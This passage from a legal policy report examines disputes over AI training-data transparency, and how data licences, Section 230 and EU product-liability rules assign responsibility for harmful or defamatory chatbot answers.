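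California replies that the law calls for general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. CAIDP, a group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secret. CAIDP and several AI researchers also argue, in a brief summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material, or the fact that a model has already seen the questions in the tests used to judge it.

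A selection of public documents can be secret even if each document is public, just as a recipe can be secret when every shop sells the ingredients. The exact proportions of a training mix, or the rules for filtering it, would be useful to a competitor. Knowing which version of Common Crawl a developer used would be much less useful, as would the name of a publisher that has already announced its licence. It is also already known that Grok trains on posts from X.

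LawAI, a legal research group, warns that some of the First Amendment arguments in xAI's appeal would also call into question California's and New York's AI safety laws, and possibly disclosure rules in finance and other fields.

Developers could reveal more without publishing everything. A regulator could inspect the full records in confidence, as the AI Office already has some power to do. A developer could also hash each training document, combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, and publish only the final hash. If a court later asked whether an article was in the data, the developer could prove that it was by supplying a few dozen hashes. Proving that an article was absent is harder, because a copy with one changed comma has a different hash. The court would need to search the text itself for close copies.

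## Who answers for faults in licensed data

Even if a forum delivers a post to a developer unaltered, the post can still be stolen, mislabelled or dangerous. The licence determines how the forum and the developer share the cost of such faults, while courts decide what either of them owes to someone who gets hurt.

### Three promises

A forum that sells its October posts could promise that it has the right to license them, that they match their description (for example, that people wrote them and that deleted posts have been removed), or that they are accurate and safe to act on.

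Licensors usually make the first promise, either that they have the right to license the data or that they will cover legal claims over it. IAB's *AI Intellectual Property and Transactions Digital Advertising Playbook* (2025), a guide from the American trade group for digital advertising, says developers will demand that licensors cover claims that their content infringes copyright or violates someone's privacy. In a model contract in AI Pay Per Crawl's *Legal Publisher AI Licensing*, the licensor warrants that it controls the rights and has authority to license them. That template names no author, so it is weak evidence of what large companies sign. Developers value these promises because, according to Terms.Law's *AI and Data Licensing*, a licence with warranties and an indemnity would replace the litigation risk of relying on fair use.

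The second promise protects the developer only as far as the contract describes the data. If a forum contracts to supply posts by human users and delivers thousands written by chatbots, it has broken the contract, even without a separate clause on quality. If the contract says only "user posts", the developer has little basis for a complaint.

Licensors usually refuse to make the third promise. The Creative Commons licence on Wikipedia's text disclaims any warranty of accuracy or ownership. PromptArmor quotes terms in which the legal publisher LexisNexis disclaims liability for "any damage, loss, or harm" from relying on web material in its AI output. LIBLICENSE's *Warranties; Indemnities; Limitations on Warranties*, a guide to licences for digital content, describes how licensors can also cap damages and exclude certain kinds of loss, in case a claim succeeds despite the disclaimer. Most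 large AI deals are confidential, so some licensors, such as medical publishers, may have promised more.

### Indemnities and caps

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. IAB advises licensors to indemnify developers only for content as delivered, not for anything the developer changed or the model generated. It also advises licensors to ask developers for an indemnity covering claims that arise from those changes and outputs. Both sides will try to keep these indemnities outside any liability cap, which is the most that a party will pay.

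Suppose a forum charges $10 million a year, follows this advice, and caps its other liability at one year's fees.

| Fault | Developer's loss | Forum pays |
|---|---|---|
| Users had pasted copyrighted books into their posts | $25 million | $25 million |
| Many of the "human" posts were machine-written | $12 million | $10 million |
| Posts gave dangerous advice, and injured readers sued | $25 million | Nothing |

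In the last case, the developer would also have to cover the forum's costs if the readers sued both companies. The forum might pay less than $10 million for the machine-written posts if the contract excluded indirect losses, such as a delayed product. An uncapped indemnity is worth no more than the forum can afford, and a small forum would go bankrupt long before paying $25 million.

Developers pass some of their risk to customers. AI suppliers usually limit their liability to the fees paid or a multiple of them, according to IAB, and they disclaim responsibility for outputs. If a pharmacy pays $200,000 a year for a chatbot and the cap is one year's fees, the pharmacy can recover at most $200,000 from the supplier, no matter how many of its customers sue.

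Forums pass risk to their users. ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification of Reddit* warns that people whose activity on Reddit leads to a lawsuit against the company may have to pay its legal fees and any damages. Dr_Jeff (2026) points out in *Defend, indemnify, hold harmless; survives termination* that this obligation continues after they close their accounts. An unpaid poster may therefore give Reddit a broader promise than Reddit gives the companies that buy the post. However, few posters could pay, and consumer law may limit what Reddit can demand.

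Publishers also risk having a chatbot credit them with something they never published. The New York Times' complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft alleges that a GPT model made up a Times article linking orange juice to a type of lymphoma. Wolff and colleagues don't specify which side pays under the usual indemnity for such inventions. IAB would have the developer pay. It also advises publishers to find out what other data the product uses, and to negotiate a right to end the licence, or just the crediting, if the association becomes unwelcome. These terms can protect a publisher's finances, but they don't correct what people have already read.

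### A dangerous home remedy

In 2021 the EU's highest court considered a health column in the Austrian newspaper Krone. The column gave the time for leaving a horseradish poultice on the skin as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.

Suppose a forum user makes the same mistake in a post, which the forum licenses to a developer. A pharmacy's chatbot, built on the developer's model, repeats the advice to a customer, who is badly burned. No court has decided such a case, so the answers in the table are predictions.

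| Party | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Poster | Probably nothing for an honest mistake | Perhaps damages for negligence, under national law |
| Forum | Probably nothing, because of platform immunity | Probably nothing, though a live feed is riskier than an archive |
| Developer | Uncertain | Probably compensation if the model composed the advice |
| Pharmacy | Uncertain, but it is the easiest to sue | Probably compensation if it offers the chatbot under its own name |

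### Liability in the United States

American courts have been reluctant to make people pay for bad advice in print. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a reference book ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. A court would probably be at least as reluctant to make a forum user pay for a typing error.

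Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects the forum because it bars anyone from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. According to Reason, if someone posts a libel on Facebook, the person who wrote it is responsible, not Meta. The law plainly covers the forum when it shows the remedy on its own site. It is less certain that the law covers selling the post to a developer, but the post is still someone else's information. Section 230 would not excuse the forum from keeping its promises to the developer.

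Whether the law protects AI answers is unsettled. Chris Cox, who co-wrote it as a congressman, thinks it doesn't. A developer might argue that its chatbot only "remixes" what other people wrote, but Daily Journal thinks this argument should fail when the false information did not exist before the chatbot published it. The horseradish remedy did exist, so a developer whose chatbot quotes a licensed post word for word has a better claim to immunity than one whose model invents a remedy. The claim gets weaker if the model merges several posts or adds that the treatment is safe for children.

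*The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reviews related cases in which courts have reached different conclusions about immunity under Section 230. A federal court in California let X keep its immunity when X used AI to moderate posts. The same court has twice declined to assume that Meta is immune when its AI tools enhance or rewrite advertisements, because the answer depends on how much Meta contributed. The Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, while the Second Circuit had earlier protected Facebook's recommendations. None of these cases involved a chatbot answering a question.

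Developers have not always tried to use Section 230 as a defence. Fortune (2025) reports that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had not claimed it in a case over harm to a user. The law may also have become less useful, because the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that it is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, call this a huge change, because the law's main benefit had been to end weak cases early.

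Even if Section 230 doesn't apply, the pharmacy's customer has to prove negligence or a defective product. Calling the chatbot a product can help the customer avoid a defense based on the constitutional protection of speech. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* describes how the family of a teenager who killed himself took this approach against Character.AI. A judge let the case proceed in 2025, and it later settled. A Los Angeles jury has since found Meta and YouTube liable for harmful platform design, according to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026). The customer's lawyers would probably focus more on the decision to build a health assistant that doesn't check treatment times against medical sources than on the single wrong remedy.

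The pharmacy can raise the same defences as the developer. But it will probably be sued first, because it invited customers to rely on the chatbot for health advice and the injured customer knows the pharmacy's name.

### Liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) revises the EU's rules on defective products. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A manufacturer must pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The directive's preamble states that software is a product and that AI developers count as manufacturers, but that information is not a product.

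A chatbot's answer is information produced by software, so lawyers can argue over whether it counts as a product. In *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, MLex expects developers to cite the Krone case, in which the court refused to treat a newspaper's advice as a defective product. But it argues that the case concerned a much simpler product, and that an AI model might count as a component of something larger.

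The European Law Institute, an independent body of legal scholars and practitioners, proposes a way to draw the line and illustrates it with a horseradish post that says eight hours instead of eight minutes:

- If a platform's AI shows the post unchanged, the platform is in the same position as a newspaper and is not liable for a defective product.
- If the AI writes its own recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong, the platform is liable as the manufacturer of defective software.
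- If several posts gave the right time but bad training made the AI choose the wrong one, the software's selection caused the injury, and the platform may be liable.

The institute says its view of where software ends and a service begins is tentative, and the EU's highest court will have to settle the question. If courts adopt this view, a developer will be safest when its chatbot quotes a post exactly, which may also be true in the United States. An exact quote does not protect the reader, who still gets the wrong time, attributed to the forum.

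The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so the customer's burns qualify. Software is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court may presume the defect once the customer shows it is likely. National law determines whether the customer's own decision to apply the poultice breaks the chain of causation. Manufacturers can't use a contract to reduce what they owe an injured person, so liability caps limit only what the companies owe each other.

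The pharmacy also counts as a manufacturer if it presents the chatbot as its own. Calling the chatbot a service may not help the pharmacy, because under the institute's test, software is a product when the public decides to use it, types the questions and judges the answers.

The forum's liability may depend on whether it sold an archive or a live feed. Data alone is not a product, so supplying an archive for training probably doesn't make the forum a manufacturer. But the preamble gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a "related service", which counts as a component of the product. A live feed of posts that a chatbot needs to answer current questions looks similar. If a court accepted the comparison, the forum could be liable for a defective component. Licensors may therefore take on more risk by selling display rights for grounding than by selling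 training rights.

The directive leaves claims for negligence and breach of contract to national law, and negligence is the only realistic claim against the person who posted the material. The EU's Digital Services Act protects platforms that only host posts, at least until they learn of a legal problem. It is unclear whether a platform keeps that protection when it sells copies of the posts.

The AI Act's data-quality rules apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or work as part of certain medical devices. The developer of such a system, not the company that sold it the data, must ensure that the data is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The developer must also examine where the data came from and look for gaps and biases. A general chatbot that mentions a home remedy is probably not high-risk, though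 a pharmacy's tool for diagnosing skin diseases might be. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Once they apply, a breach could support a negligence claim.

### False answers about people and companies

Courts have said more about AI answers that damage reputations than about those that cause physical injury. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement, partly because a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that developers prefer to win on such grounds because they then don't risk a ruling that they have no immunity.

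In a similar case, the activist Robby Starbuck says Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July a Delaware judge rejected Google's attempt to end the case early, applying ordinary defamation rules and leaving the new questions about AI for later.

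In LG München I (2026), the regional court in Munich granted two publishing companies an interim injunction against Google, whose AI Overviews had described them as known for dubious business practices and subscription traps. Google's AI had apparently attributed another company's conduct to the publishers, though none of the linked pages connected them with that company. The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements, so Google could not claim the protection that search engines have for other people's content. It also rejected the argument that users could check the links.

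The judgment matters for licensors because the court considered whether the publishers could have sued the websites Google had drawn on. They had no claim, because those sites had never made the accusation. A newspaper remains responsible for a libel in its own article, but on this reasoning it is not responsible for one that a model creates by combining the article with other material.

Google says its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). That argument works better when the overview stays close to its sources. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) describes a trademark case that Google won in Berlin four days later. The overviews in that case told users where to buy cheap imitations of branded perfumes, and every statement matched a linked search result.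 Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that other German courts have accepted liability for AI answers in principle, and that one of those cases may go to the Federal Court of Justice.

### Whether licensors should share liability

The case for sharing liability starts from what the forum knows. It can see that moderators have removed the horseradish post or banned the account, or that twenty replies say "minutes, not hours". If the forum leaves this out of its feed, the developer may have no way to find out. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, and here that might be the forum. A forum that is paid for its posts and never liable for their content has little financial reason to pass on warnings. The usual reason for protecting platforms is that they can't check everything their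 users say, but that reason is weaker when a forum chooses to sell those posts to the maker of a health chatbot.

But forums could not practically guarantee the accuracy of every post. Reddit's "other revenue" for 2025, which includes licensing, comes to about half a cent per post or comment on the site. A forum that had to give such a guarantee would probably stop licensing its health discussions, and a small forum could hardly get insurance.

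The developer chooses the posts, combines them with other sources and knows what the product is for. It can also test the model's answers, which the forum never sees, for instance against a database of medical facts like the one Alber and colleagues used. People who read the remedy on the forum can also read the replies that correct it, but a model may repeat the remedy without the corrections. When a model has learned from billions of posts, an injured customer can rarely show which one produced the answer, but a service that uses grounding can keep a record of the posts it fetched.

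The developer is better placed to answer for accuracy because it controls selection and testing. The forum should be responsible for reporting what only it knows. A licence could require it to report deletions, bans and corrections within a day, and to pay a share of the damages if it doesn't. Suppose moderators remove the horseradish post on Monday and the chatbot repeats it on Friday. The forum should bear part of the loss if it never reported the removal, but the developer should pay if it ignored the report. A licensor that charges extra for medically checked content has less excuse for errors, because it is selling accuracy.
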